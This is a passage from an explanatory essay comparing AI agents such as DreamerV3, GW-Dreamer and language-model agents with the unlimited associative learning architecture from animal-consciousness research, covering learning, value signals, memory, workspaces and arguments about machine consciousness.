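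1. The sequence model combines its previous state, the previous sensory code and the agent's last action into a new recurrent state, h, which carries information from the past.
2. The dynamics predictor uses h to predict the sensory code before taking the new input into account.
3. The encoder combines h with the input to produce the actual code, z.
4. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward (r), to predict whether the episode will continue (c), and to reconstruct the input.
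5. The actor uses h and z to choose an action, and the critic uses them to estimate the total reward still to come.

*When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes the code predicted in step 2 as a prior and the code from step 3 as a posterior. The difference between them is a sensory prediction error. Training reduces this error along with errors in the other predictions:

prediction loss = −log p(x | h, z) − log p(r | h, z) − log p(c | h, z)

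dynamics loss = max(1, KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)])

The prediction loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the input, reward or continuation that actually occurred. In the dynamics loss, q is the encoder's distribution over codes, p is the predicted distribution, and KL measures how much they differ. If the encoder is certain of one code, KL is about 2.3 when the predictor gave that code a probability of 0.1, and 0.69 when it gave a probability of 0.5. The second value is below the floor of 1, so training doesn't adjust that prediction.

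A third term, the representation loss, uses the same formula as the dynamics loss but has a tenth of the weight. The dynamics loss moves the prediction towards the encoder's code, while the representation loss moves the code towards the prediction, which makes the codes easier to predict.

The agent also keeps a store of past experience, which engineers call a replay buffer. Training starts from moments in this store, and the world model imagines about 15 steps onward from each, using the actor's choices. The critic learns to predict the return from each imagined state:

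return = reward + 0.997 × (0.05 × critic's estimate + 0.95 × return from the next step)

The critic's estimate stands in for rewards beyond the imagined steps. If an action leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it. A small bonus for varied behaviour keeps the actor exploring.

### What it achieved

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including Atari games, mazes and simulated robots. It generally matched or beat methods designed for each type of task. By stopping different errors from shaping the agent's codes, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing the input and much less on predicting reward and value. This resembles the 2016 account, in which the animal forms a compound percept of the ball before the ball has any value.

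Their hardest test was finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, where every episode takes place in a new random world. The agent had to obtain 12 items in order, ending with the diamond, and earned one point for each. DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Three other algorithms found none. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 was finding diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

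DreamerV3's results are less impressive in the Animal-AI Environment, a virtual laboratory with tasks from research on animal cognition. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that, after training on an 11-stage curriculum, DreamerV3 would have placed 25th out of 64 in an earlier competition, just ahead of a simple hand-written program. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, would have placed 61st.

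### DreamerV3 and the UAL units

| UAL architecture | Closest part of DreamerV3 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory integrating unit | Encoder and sequence model | Well: they combine pictures and other readings in the light of recent events |
| Motor integrating unit | Actor | Partly: it chooses one action at a time and stores no sequence as a whole |
| Value unit | Reward predictor and critic | Partly: they learn value, but from a reward rule that the designer wrote |
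| Memory unit | Replay buffer, recurrent state and connection strengths | Partly: three different parts share the job |
| Association unit | The combined state of h and z | Partly: the other parts read it, but value doesn't feed back into it |
| Efference copy | The last action, as an input to the sequence model | Well |

The efference copy is clearer in DreamerV3 than in the 2016 figure, where it goes to the unit that computes the reward error. DreamerV3 uses the agent's last action to predict the next sensory code, so when the agent turns its camera, the resulting shift in the image produces little prediction error.

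The motor side is much simpler than in the UAL architecture. In Minecraft, the actor picks one of 25 actions at each step, some of them ready-made, such as crafting a tool. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster, because breaking one normally means holding a button for hundreds of steps, and an agent choosing at random would almost never hold it that long. An animal with UAL is supposed to assemble compound actions like these itself and learn each one as a unit.

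The combined state resembles a central association unit because the actor, critic and predictors all depend on it. But it is only a weak bottleneck, since the recurrent state of the standard model has 8,192 units, compared with the 12,288 numbers in a Minecraft image. The design also doesn't force objects or events to compete for a place in the combined state.

### When a new compound starts to predict reward

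Suppose that a trained agent enters a world where a light and a whirr together mean food five steps later, while either alone means nothing. The food counts as a reward of 1. The design implies the following sequence, although Hafner and colleagues don't report a conditioning experiment of this kind:

1. The agent meets the pair for the first time. The dynamics predictor didn't expect it, so the sensory prediction error is large. When the food arrives, the reward predictor is wrong too. The agent's behaviour doesn't change yet, but the whole episode enters the replay buffer.
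2. Training replays the episode. The errors change the sequence model so that h carries information about the pair across the five steps, and they change the reward predictor so that it expects food at the right moment. Episodes with only the light or only the whirr teach it to expect nothing.
3. The critic learns from imagined sequences that start with the pair. Its estimate approaches 0.997<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.985, because each step of delay slightly reduces the value of the food.
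4. The actor practises in the same imagined sequences. Going towards the food brings more than the critic expected, so this action becomes more likely.
5. The next time the light and whirr appear together, the agent heads for the food.

The networks have several layers and can do more than add up their inputs, so they could also learn negative patterning. A second new compound that came before the light and whirr could gain value in the same way, because the return includes the critic's estimate, as in the temporal-difference rule. DreamerV3 therefore has the components needed for compound learning, learning across a gap and second-order conditioning in one system, and nothing in its design is specific to these stimuli.

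### The reward and its current worth

A reward rule fixed in advance doesn't by itself distinguish these agents from animals, since evolution also made food rewarding before any particular animal was born. In Minecraft, the designers' rule gives a point for each new item, adds 0.01 for each heart of health the player regains, and subtracts 0.01 for each one lost.

The greater difference is in how the agent handles a change of value. The Minecraft agent receives its hunger level as an input, so it could learn to seek food only when hungry if the reward rule favored doing so. After enough experience with and without hunger, it could start or stop seeking food as soon as its hunger changed. This would satisfy part of the requirement for quick revaluation.

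DreamerV3 has more difficulty with a change it has never encountered. If a familiar food suddenly made the agent ill, the reward predictor would first have to learn this. The actor would then need more training in imagined sequences before the agent stopped approaching the signals for that food. The agent wouldn't have to encounter those signals again, which is an advantage over the simplest methods. But it chooses actions "without lookahead", so it can't use its world model at the moment of choice to infer that the food is now bad. It therefore needs further training before it can match an animal that avoids the signal the very next time it appears.

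A designer could close this gap by making the agent plan before it acts, as other world-model agents do. Whether an agent's values must ultimately come from maintaining itself is a separate dispute.

### Trials and updates

Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) observed in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* that leading AI systems often needed orders of magnitude more experience or built-in knowledge than people or other animals. DreamerV3's 100 million steps in Minecraft far exceed the five rounds in which fruit flies learned second-order conditioning, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. DreamerV3 begins with random connections and has to learn to see, whereas a fly hatches with a working brain. A fairer comparison would use the number of pairings a trained agent needs to learn about one new compound, which the Minecraft result doesn't show.

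DreamerV3 learns a lot from each experience. In Minecraft, training uses each step about 32 times on average and updates the agent's connections once every 32 steps of play. Larger versions also needed less experience to reach the same performance. When Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on a set of Atari games with only two hours of play per game, it outperformed most of the other methods.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) studies another way to reduce the need for experience, in which agents use a language model's existing knowledge to build a model of a world they can only partly observe. It compares them with a DreamerV3 agent that gets 1,000 episodes of practice in each environment and, in one condition, starts with the same demonstrations in its buffer. Like animals, the language-model agents don't have to learn everything from their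 own trials.

Grimaud, Longin and Herzig (2024), in *SNN-based online learning of concepts and action laws in an open world*, instead used a network of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as biological neurons do. Their agent learns a new concept from one example and stores each action as a starting situation, a movement and an outcome. Because the outcome is part of the memory, a design like this could also support quick revaluation.

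### A store for training or a memory for acting?

DreamerV3's buffer holds up to 5 million steps. In Minecraft that is about 69 hours of play, gathered from 64 copies of the game running at once. The agent does not use the buffer while acting, so the buffer differs from the engrams of the 2016 circuit, although it resembles a memory unit in keeping whole sequences. DreamerV3 recognises a familiar object through its connection strengths and remembers recent events through h.

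The buffer corresponds better to the replay of past experiences in animal brains, which Juliani and colleagues compare with replay in artificial agents. They distinguish replay from preplay, the simulation of future experiences in a limited setting, and from mental time travel, which can involve quite different surroundings and ways of behaving. DreamerV3's imagined sequences are closest to preplay, since they start from real moments, last about 15 steps and follow the actor's current policy.

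DreamerV3's short-term memory may also be a weakness. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that DreamerV3 finds diamonds only occasionally because its recurrent state doesn't retain information long enough, and proposes adding a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Grimaud and colleagues' agent is closer to the UAL memory unit because it queries its memory of concepts whenever it makes a decision.

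### Errors in training and signals in action

DreamerV3 learns by backpropagation, a method that works backwards from an error at a network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. These backward signals change the network's connections, but not what the network is representing at that moment. Re-entrant connections in an animal's brain, by contrast, change its representation of a ball while the animal is still looking at it.

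Once trained, the agent needs only the encoder, the sequence model and the actor to act. Deleting the critic, the decoder, all the predictors and the replay buffer would not change its behavior. In the 2016 circuit, by contrast, the value unit activates the motor unit and the memory unit supplies expectations during perception.

DreamerV3 still has one loop through which recent memory and perception have some influence on each other. The recurrent state affects how the encoder processes the current input, and the resulting code affects the next recurrent state. If a ball stays in view for one second of Minecraft, information about it goes round this loop 20 times. But the agent doesn't compute a sensory prediction error and use it to revise the code before acting. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* proposes adding iterative reasoning to such agents, which would bring them closer to this kind of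 processing.

DreamerV3 has few two-way signals outside training, and how much this matters depends on the claim being tested. UAL is an ability to learn, so the parts used in training count as part of the system when the question is whether the agent has UAL. If DreamerV3 passed all five tests with one new compound, it would show that UAL can work with few two-way signals outside training, which would count against a strict version of the architecture claim. The claim that the architecture is sufficient for consciousness concerns how the parts interact while an animal perceives something, and an error signal that arrives during later training can't be part of that interaction.

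However, machines can have the re-entrant connections that DreamerV3 mostly lacks. Seth, McKinstry and colleagues (2004), in *Visual binding through reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronization in a brain-based device*, built Darwin VIII, a mobile robot with a value system and a simulated visual system. Two-way connections between its simulated brain areas let groups of neurons become active in synchrony, which bound an object's colour and shape together. But the robot's task was visual discrimination, which is far more limited than open-ended learning.

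### Learning after training

DreamerV3 trains while it interacts with its surroundings, so it keeps learning until someone switches training off. Engineers usually freeze an agent's connections when they put it to use, but DreamerV3 doesn't require this.

Carrying knowledge from one task to the next is a bigger problem. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for every task, but they didn't train one agent on all of them, and they leave building a single world model across many domains to future work. The Minecraft agent learns that it needs wood to make a pickaxe, but an agent that starts an Atari game can't use anything the Minecraft agent learned. An animal with UAL builds on earlier learning throughout its life. The published results are therefore better evidence that the learning method is general than that any single agent is.

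### Agents with an explicit workspace

*Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen, 2025) combined a world model like DreamerV3's with a global workspace. Its agent, GW-Dreamer, has to move a shape to the centre of a small picture and point it upwards. The agent's two inputs are the picture and a list of attributes such as position, size and colour.

A separate encoder handles each input. The workspace adds the two encodings in adjustable proportions and compresses the sum into ten numbers. Before the agent starts to learn the task, Maytié and colleagues train the workspace so that either input can be reconstructed from those ten numbers, even if the other is missing. They then freeze the workspace. The world model learns to predict the next state of the workspace, and the actor practises on imagined sequences of these states.

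Maytié and colleagues counted how many steps each agent took to reach 75 per cent of the best performance that any agent achieved:

| Agent | World model? | Workspace? | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pictures only | No | No | Just under 1,000,000 |
| PPO with both inputs compressed separately | No | No | 400,000 |
| PPO with a workspace | No | Yes | 200,000 |
| Dreamer, with or without compressed inputs | Yes | No | 200,000 |
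| GW-Dreamer | Yes | Yes | 20,000 |

The experimenters also removed one of the two inputs after training. The agents with a workspace still performed well, but the experimenters had to set the workspace to give all its weight to the remaining input. The other agents that used both inputs failed completely.

The tenfold gain doesn't count the experience used to train the workspace beforehand. GW-Dreamer's final performance was also slightly worse than standard Dreamer's, and the comparison used a single simple task. The result is evidence that a shared code for several senses can speed up learning, but not that learning new compounds requires one.

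GW-Dreamer's workspace is also closer to the sensory integrating unit than to the central association unit. It receives only sensory information, not value, memory or movement. Its two inputs keep equal weights during learning, so they don't compete. When Maytié and colleagues gave the workspace a picture and a list of attributes that didn't match in colour and size, the reconstructed picture was halfway between them. The workspace's ten numbers form a narrow bottleneck of the kind that Jablonka and Ginsburg added in 2025, but the workspace mixes its inputs instead of selecting among them as the 1998 workspace does.

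The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planning agents that use top-down attention to select parts of a scene, an idea taken from how the global workspace selects information. This is meant to help agents cope with situations unlike those they trained on, and the thesis doesn't claim to explain consciousness. Combining this mechanism with GW-Dreamer's shared code would come closer to the simplified UAL architecture, provided that memory and value also had access to the workspace.

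### Has anyone simulated the UAL architecture?

No published simulation of the complete UAL architecture seems to exist. In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, Jablonka and her co-authors argue that a machine capable of learning in any domain would need the dynamics of this architecture, but they set out requirements and don't report a working system. In *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, Safron (2022) connects UAL with predictive world models and workspaces. The theory describes the brain as a set of networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs and are linked by shared codes. This description also fits GW-Dreamer. Safron's paper is also theoretical, and it holds that a workspace produces consciousness only in an agent with a body and a coherent model of space, time and cause.

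Each existing model covers only part of the architecture. A full simulation would have to let the value and memory units influence perception while the agent acts, as they do in the 2016 figure.

DreamerV3 offers an easier way to start testing whether those connections matter. Researchers could train one version whose encoder receives h, as it does now, and another whose encoder receives only the current input, then compare how quickly each learned about new compounds, with and without a time gap. If removing the connection made no difference, the case for two-way connections in compound learning would be weaker. If removing it slowed the learning of compounds but not of single features, the architecture would gain some of the direct support it now lacks.

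## Agents built on language models

Unlike DreamerV3, an agent built on a language model starts with connections already shaped by training on vast amounts of text, and it records most of what it learns later as text.

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, which pass each token's representation through a stack of layers. A model's connection strengths, or weights, normally stay fixed after release, but its context changes. The context is the text and images that the model reads before each prediction.

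To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in an ordinary program. The program puts a goal and the latest observations into the context, and the model writes a plan or a next step. The program carries out the step with a tool, such as a search engine or a robot's motors, adds the result to the context, and repeats the loop. Because the context is limited in length, most agents can also save notes in files and read them later.

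### Attention as an associative memory

Each layer of a transformer uses attention to fetch information from earlier tokens. Every earlier token has a key, which determines what it matches, and some content to pass on. (Engineers call the content a "value", but it has nothing to do with reward.) The current token has a query. Comparing the query with each key gives a match score, and a formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

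weight of an item = e<sup>its score</sup> ÷ sum of e<sup>score</sup> over all items

Suppose the context records that food followed a ball and that nothing followed a bell. When the ball appears again, it matches the first record with a score of 4 and the second with a score of 1. Since e<sup>4</sup> is about 54.6 and e<sup>1</sup> about 2.7, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the layer passes on mostly "food". The layer has used part of a stored pattern to retrieve the rest, as the memory unit in the UAL architecture must do.

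This kind of lookup can also solve negative patterning. Suppose there are three records, in which food followed A alone, food followed B alone, and nothing followed A and B together. Each stimulus adds 1.5 to a record's score if its presence or absence matches the record, and subtracts 1.5 if it doesn't. The pair scores 3 against its own record and 0 against the other two, so the expectation of food is only 0.09. For A alone it is 0.95. The lookup succeeds because it compares whole records, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule adds up separate strengths for A and B.

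### Three places to learn

| Where learning occurs | What changes | UAL abilities it could support | Value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | Compounds, chains and time gaps, usually over many examples | Rewards that the developers define | Errors about the next token, and about reward |
| Current context | The text the model reads | All five, while the record fits in the context | Rewards appear as text | None that changes the weights |
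| Stored notes | Files outside the model | Long time gaps, and building on earlier learning | Whatever the agent writes down | Only if the agent compares results with expectations and records the difference |

During training, the model's error on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error falls as that probability rises, from 1.39 at 0.25 to 0.69 at 0.5. For a system whose input is text, this is close to a sensory prediction error. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which better answers earn more reward. As in DreamerV3, these errors change the weights but don't revise what the network is representing at that moment.

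Learning in context is much faster. If the text states that a light leads to the ball and the ball leads to food, the model can follow the chain in its written reasoning. Adding a sentence that says the food is now poisonous can change the model's response to both the ball and the light, which the temporal-difference rule couldn't do. The record of the light also doesn't fade like a decaying trace.

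The three places interact. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram used reinforcement learning to train models to use a fixed set of notes well, and their accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points.

### Does a reward in the context teach anything?

Reward strengthens associations in animals, but it is less clear that a reward written into a context does the same.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that it does. They gave a model a problem, scored its answer with a number, and put the answer and score into the context before the next attempt. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24, and it also scored its own answers. Within 50 attempts it solved 90 per cent of 100 puzzles at least once, compared with 49 per cent when the attempts were independent. Performance fell when they set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts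 in the context.

They also looked at another model's attention heads, the separate lookups within each layer. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29 per cent), attention to an earlier answer was correlated with its score, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Some heads attended more to high-scoring answers and others to low-scoring ones. But good and bad answers also differ in their wording, so the heads may have been responding to that rather than to the scores.

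In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) changed the scores but kept the answers, to test whether models learn from the scores or from the answers themselves. They used coding problems and a text-based science laboratory. A model improved about as much with random scores, or none, as with correct ones. Even when the scores were reversed, so that the best attempts had the worst scores, it did much better than with no earlier attempts. In a second test, six models each saw the same five attempts with different scores. Only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem showed an improvement that depended on the scores being correct, and 213 showed no improvement.

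Seeing an earlier attempt mainly made the model more likely to repeat it. With ten earlier programs in the context and no scores, the share of new programs that copied one of them rose from 16 to 34 per cent. Adding correct scores as a reward had a small effect in the right direction, raising copying of the best program from 1.8 to 3.0 per cent and lowering copying of the worst from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent.

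The two studies used different setups, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. Song and colleagues mostly used larger models and kept as many attempts as would fit, while Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-sized models and showed them at most ten. Today's strongest models may make better use of scores than the models in either study. But the experiment with reversed scores is the more direct test of value. If a rat returned as readily to a place where it got shocks as to one where it got food, nobody would say that reinforcement had guided its learning, even if it ran the maze faster than before.

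### Value signals inside the model

A model might also have an internal estimate of how well things are going, apart from any scores in the text. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for one by training small networks, called probes, on a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any of its answer, a probe using less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer could partly predict whether the answer would be correct. Xu and colleagues call these neurons "value neurons".

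Switching off the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer of a model with 7 billion weights cut its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75 to 37 per cent, but barely changed its recall of facts. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

A second group, the "dopamine neurons", tracked changes in expected success as the model wrote out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues estimated the chance of success at the end of each paragraph by having the model finish the answer many times from that point. If 30 per cent of the answers were correct before a paragraph and 80 per cent after it, the prediction error would be about 0.5. In their examples, one such neuron's activity peaked at a crucial step and dipped at a mistake. Switching off value neurons in early layers made the error signal in later layers harder to read.

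These results suggest that value and prediction error can arise in a network that nobody designed to have a value unit. Xu and colleagues call the evidence from switching off neurons preliminary, partly because the value neurons overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity, and switching those off might disrupt reasoning even if they had nothing to do with value. The signal also differs from the one in the UAL architecture because it concerns the chance of a correct answer, has no link to the needs of a body, and doesn't change the weights while the model is in use.

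Researchers could adapt the experiment that overcame blocking in rats by activating a model's "dopamine neurons" just after one of several events in the context, then testing whether the model later favoured that event. If it did, the signal would act as reinforcement as well as track success.

### What agents keep in their notes

Notes could serve as a memory unit that lasts beyond a single context if the agent writes down something useful. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes Continual-ARC, a test in which grid puzzles disappear and later return with new inputs. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses one unit of the agent's budget, and failing to solve the puzzle uses all 16. Useful notes should let the agent solve a returning puzzle with less of its budget.

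When three agent programs chose what to record in their notes, the notes reduced their costs by almost nothing. One program loaded its notes nearly every time it returned to a puzzle, but they contained only general advice. When the experimenters told the same programs to store one working piece of code per puzzle, the programs cut between 17 and 62 per cent of the cost that learning could have removed.

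The failure was therefore in choosing what to store. An animal with UAL has to pick out the pattern worth keeping without such an instruction.

### A language model in control of a humanoid

Language models also use notes to carry what they learn in practice into a test in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The benchmarking firm gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

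OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but handling loose objects was much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

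A model that saves code for a sequence of movements and reuses it in a new room stores something like a compound action in memory. This is closer to the UAL motor unit than DreamerV3's one-step choices are. But the total of 61 doesn't separate what Astra learned during practice from what it could already do. Comparing it with the same model after no practice would measure the difference.

Anthropic found in earlier tests that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that could already move the robot. The motor unit in the 2016 circuit similarly combines ready-made movements from lower circuits.

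Speed is another limit. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the long delays between commands to slow reasoning and internet connections. An animal has to predict the effects of its own movement while it is moving, so a language model that issues a command every few seconds would have to leave that prediction to a faster controller. If real-time control matters more than learning, as Godfrey-Smith thinks, this limit is more important than the success rate.

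### Why the behavioural tests say little here

A language model could probably pass a written version of every UAL test. To test revaluation, an experimenter can write that the food now causes illness, and the model can reply that it would avoid the ball. A rat has to learn this by eating the food and getting sick. The model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment and of how the animals behaved.

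Better tests could remove these shortcuts by using invented symbols or images, never mentioning reward or learning, and letting the model learn from the consequences of its actions that an outcome had turned bad. Passing would show that the model can learn in this open-ended way. But it could do so by writing out the rules and reasoning about them, as a person does with a logic puzzle, and it learned to reason from text written by people who already had UAL. Passing would therefore be much weaker evidence for the architecture in a model than in an animal.

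Evidence about the architecture would have to come from inside the model, and the five units suggest what to look for:

- **Compounds:** a representation of a new pair that is distinct from those of its parts. Removing it should stop the model responding to the pair but not to either part.
- **Value:** a signal that changes when an outcome turns bad, before the model writes anything about it. Restoring the old signal should bring back the old choice while leaving the model's description of the outcome intact.
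- **A common centre:** a limited set of representations that perception, memory, value and action all use. Disrupting it should impair complex learning more than simple recall.
- **Two-way connections:** results from later stages that change how earlier stages represent the same item.

The requirement for re-entrant connections is a problem for standard transformers. Within one prediction, signals travel only up through the layers, and later tokens don't alter the representations of earlier ones. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom only after the model has turned it into a token and read that token back. Whether this loop counts as re-entrant depends on whether the architecture for unlimited associative learning needs units to influence one another during processing, as the definition of re-entrant connections implies, or only needs information to return eventually.

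### A workspace made of text

The wrapper program can supply loops and divisions that the model lacks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that if global workspace theory is right, it would be easy to make a conscious language agent out of existing parts. They derive four conditions from the theory:

1. The system has modules that work in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the workspace influence which ones win.
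3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, including by making them more coherent.
4. It broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start with agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town. Each agent stores its observations, beliefs and plans in one long text file. When it has to act, it retrieves the entries that are most recent, important and relevant. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these agents fall short because everything enters the same file, so there are no clearly separate modules and nothing has to compete to get in.

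The modified design has separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A competition function periodically selects the 10 most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that rank highest for importance, relevance and recency. Only these 50 items can enter the workspace, which makes plans, chooses actions and sends results back to the belief and planning modules. The design requires no change to the language model.

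In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design, the perception module sends information to the rest of the system but receives none back. They defend this by arguing that a conscious system would surely stay conscious if someone added a module with a one-way connection to it. That seems right, but such a system would keep its original two-way connections, whereas the only perception module in their design is one-way. The 2016 UAL circuit sends predictions down to the sensory units, so their design wouldn't match that circuit even if it satisfied workspace theory. The design also has no body whose needs could determine what is valuable, only scores that the language model assigns.

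Their design also faces the problem of the imaginary ten-neuron animal because, as they acknowledge, a network of about five neurons could come close to meeting the four conditions. They are sympathetic to this objection and reply that consciousness may also need something more, such as the capacity to think or act as an agent, which language agents would have and five neurons would not. If open-ended learning is the minimum requirement instead, a language agent could meet it only if learning through context and notes is the right kind of learning.

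### Must a conscious system keep learning?

Hoel argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026) that learning through context is not the right kind of learning. The argument begins with how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They compare what the theory predicts from a system's internal workings with what they infer from its behaviour, including its reports.

A model with fixed weights always gives the same output probabilities for the same context. In principle, a giant lookup table could therefore replace it without any change in behaviour. The table would be absurdly large, since with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10<sup>47</sup> contexts of just ten tokens, but Hoel's argument needs only the principle. Suppose a theory says that the model is conscious:

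- If it says that the table is not conscious, its predictions differ for two systems whose behaviour is identical. Hoel counts such a theory as false.
- If it says that the table is conscious too, it depends only on behaviour, so no observation could ever contradict it. Hoel calls such a theory trivial.

Hoel concludes that no testable and informative theory could count the model as conscious. The argument doesn't apply to a system that keeps learning, because such a system's response to the same input changes with experience, which a fixed table can't reproduce. A conversation doesn't count as this kind of learning, since the program feeds the model the whole history again at every turn.

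The first branch is the weakest part of the argument. If everyone agrees that the table is not conscious, then its humanlike behaviour is misleading, and a theory on which it is not conscious is correct. The mismatch between the theory and the behaviour could equally count against relying on behaviour. Hoel considers counting behaviour as evidence only in humans, and replies that nothing a language model did could then be evidence of its consciousness. That would leave the question open rather than disprove that language models are conscious.

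The difference between learning and rereading is also less sharp than the argument suggests. Chance aside, a brain in exactly the same physical state would also give the same response to the same input. The difference is that a brain stores the past in its own connections, while the agent stores it in text outside a fixed network. Hoel suggests that the crucial kind of learning might be one in which memory can't be separated from processing. That claim about consciousness doesn't follow just from requiring theories to be testable.

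Hoel's disproof also covers only the model, not the program around it. An agent that saves notes on Monday may answer the same question differently on Friday, so the agent as a whole changes with experience even though its model doesn't. Hoel's conclusion therefore doesn't directly contradict Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose claim is about the whole agent. Hoel leaves open whether a model could be conscious during training, but doubts that attaching a small learning module would make it conscious of its conversations.

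Hoel requires learning to be under way during every conscious moment. This is stricter than anything in the UAL theory, which allows newborn babies to be conscious before they can show UAL. Researchers could test Hoel's requirement if they could briefly block all lasting and short-term changes in a person's synapses while leaving the signals between neurons intact. If the person went on describing what they saw, that would be evidence against the requirement, but UAL theorists could accept it.

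## The robot the authors propose, and whether a machine would count

Hoel's requirement for a conscious machine concerns learning alone. The UAL theorists have set out requirements of their own, which also cover the machine's body and its values. In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?* (2021), Jablonka and her co-authors, Bronfman and Ginsburg, start from what they saw as a major obstacle to conscious robots: nobody had managed to build an AI agent that could learn in any domain. Their argument has two steps:

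1. A machine that learns in any domain needs the dynamics of a UAL architecture.
2. A machine with that architecture has to be highly sensitive to its environment and have an ultimate value, such as self-persistence, that gives all its behaviour and learning a shared context.

A shared context helps an agent compare unlike things. Suppose a robot can recharge, cool down or inspect a strange object. If it ranks these options by how much each would help it keep running, recharging ranks lower when the battery is full, and no designer has to set the order in advance. Jablonka and Ginsburg likewise describe animals with UAL as pursuing goals that depend on physiological needs, whose priority can change.

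### Soft materials and a developing body

Jablonka and her co-authors suggest that engineers may have to make such a robot from "soft" materials, which respond to a wide range of environmental conditions. This makes sense for an open-ended learner, because nobody can say in advance which conditions will matter, and a rigid robot detects only what its designers gave it sensors for. A skin that stretches, warms up and wears thin gives the robot more to learn from.

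The suggestion also fits Jablonka and Ginsburg's view of living matter. They use "vivaciousness" to mean the plastic inner activity that a living system needs to stay alive. They link it to water-based materials and to processes that explore possibilities partly at random, then stabilise some of them.

The real requirement is sensitivity, and soft materials are one way to meet it. A rigid robot with thousands of sensors might detect more than a soft one, and a soft limb can bend without affecting what the robot learns.

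The robot may also need to develop its body and behaviour together, in stages. It might start with a few joints and coarse senses, learn to control them, and then gain more joints and finer senses. Each stage would limit the number of movements and compound stimuli it had to explore, and later stages could build on what it had learned. A curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks, like the one DreamerV3 completed in the Animal-AI Environment, offers part of this benefit but leaves the body unchanged.

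### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

The ultimate value is the easiest part of the proposal to express in numbers. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each bodily need a setpoint, which is its ideal level. "Drive" measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and reward is the reduction in drive that an outcome brings:

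drive = (sum of |setpoint − level|<sup>n</sup> over all needs)<sup>1/m</sup>

reward = drive before − drive after

The numbers n and m control the shape of the function. Suppose n is 4, m is 2, the setpoint for energy is 10, and a portion of food adds 3. If energy is the only need away from its setpoint, the drive is the square of the energy deficit.

| State before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
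|---|---|---|---|
| Energy at 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Energy at 6 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Energy at 9 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Energy at 4, water 6 below its setpoint | 50.9 | 37.1 | 13.8 |

The same food is more rewarding when the agent is hungrier, less rewarding when it is also very thirsty, and punishing when it is nearly full. The agent also avoids risk. At an energy level of 4, one guaranteed portion is worth 27, while an even chance of two portions or none is worth 18 on average.

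Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from the setpoints, as long as it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the first drive minus the last. An agent that let its drive rise from 36 to 100 before bringing it down to 0 would earn 36 in total, the same as one that went straight to 0. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the agent earns only 26 by the detour and still earns 36 by the direct route.

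This formula could provide the reward term, λ, in the 2016 circuit, where value depends on how far the body is from balance. It may also explain a thirsty animal's early relief. Food and water take time to affect the body, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates their effect from taste and other sensations in the mouth. An antelope could then be rewarded for drinking long before its blood recovered. An animal could also overeat if very tasty food seems to meet a need better than it does.

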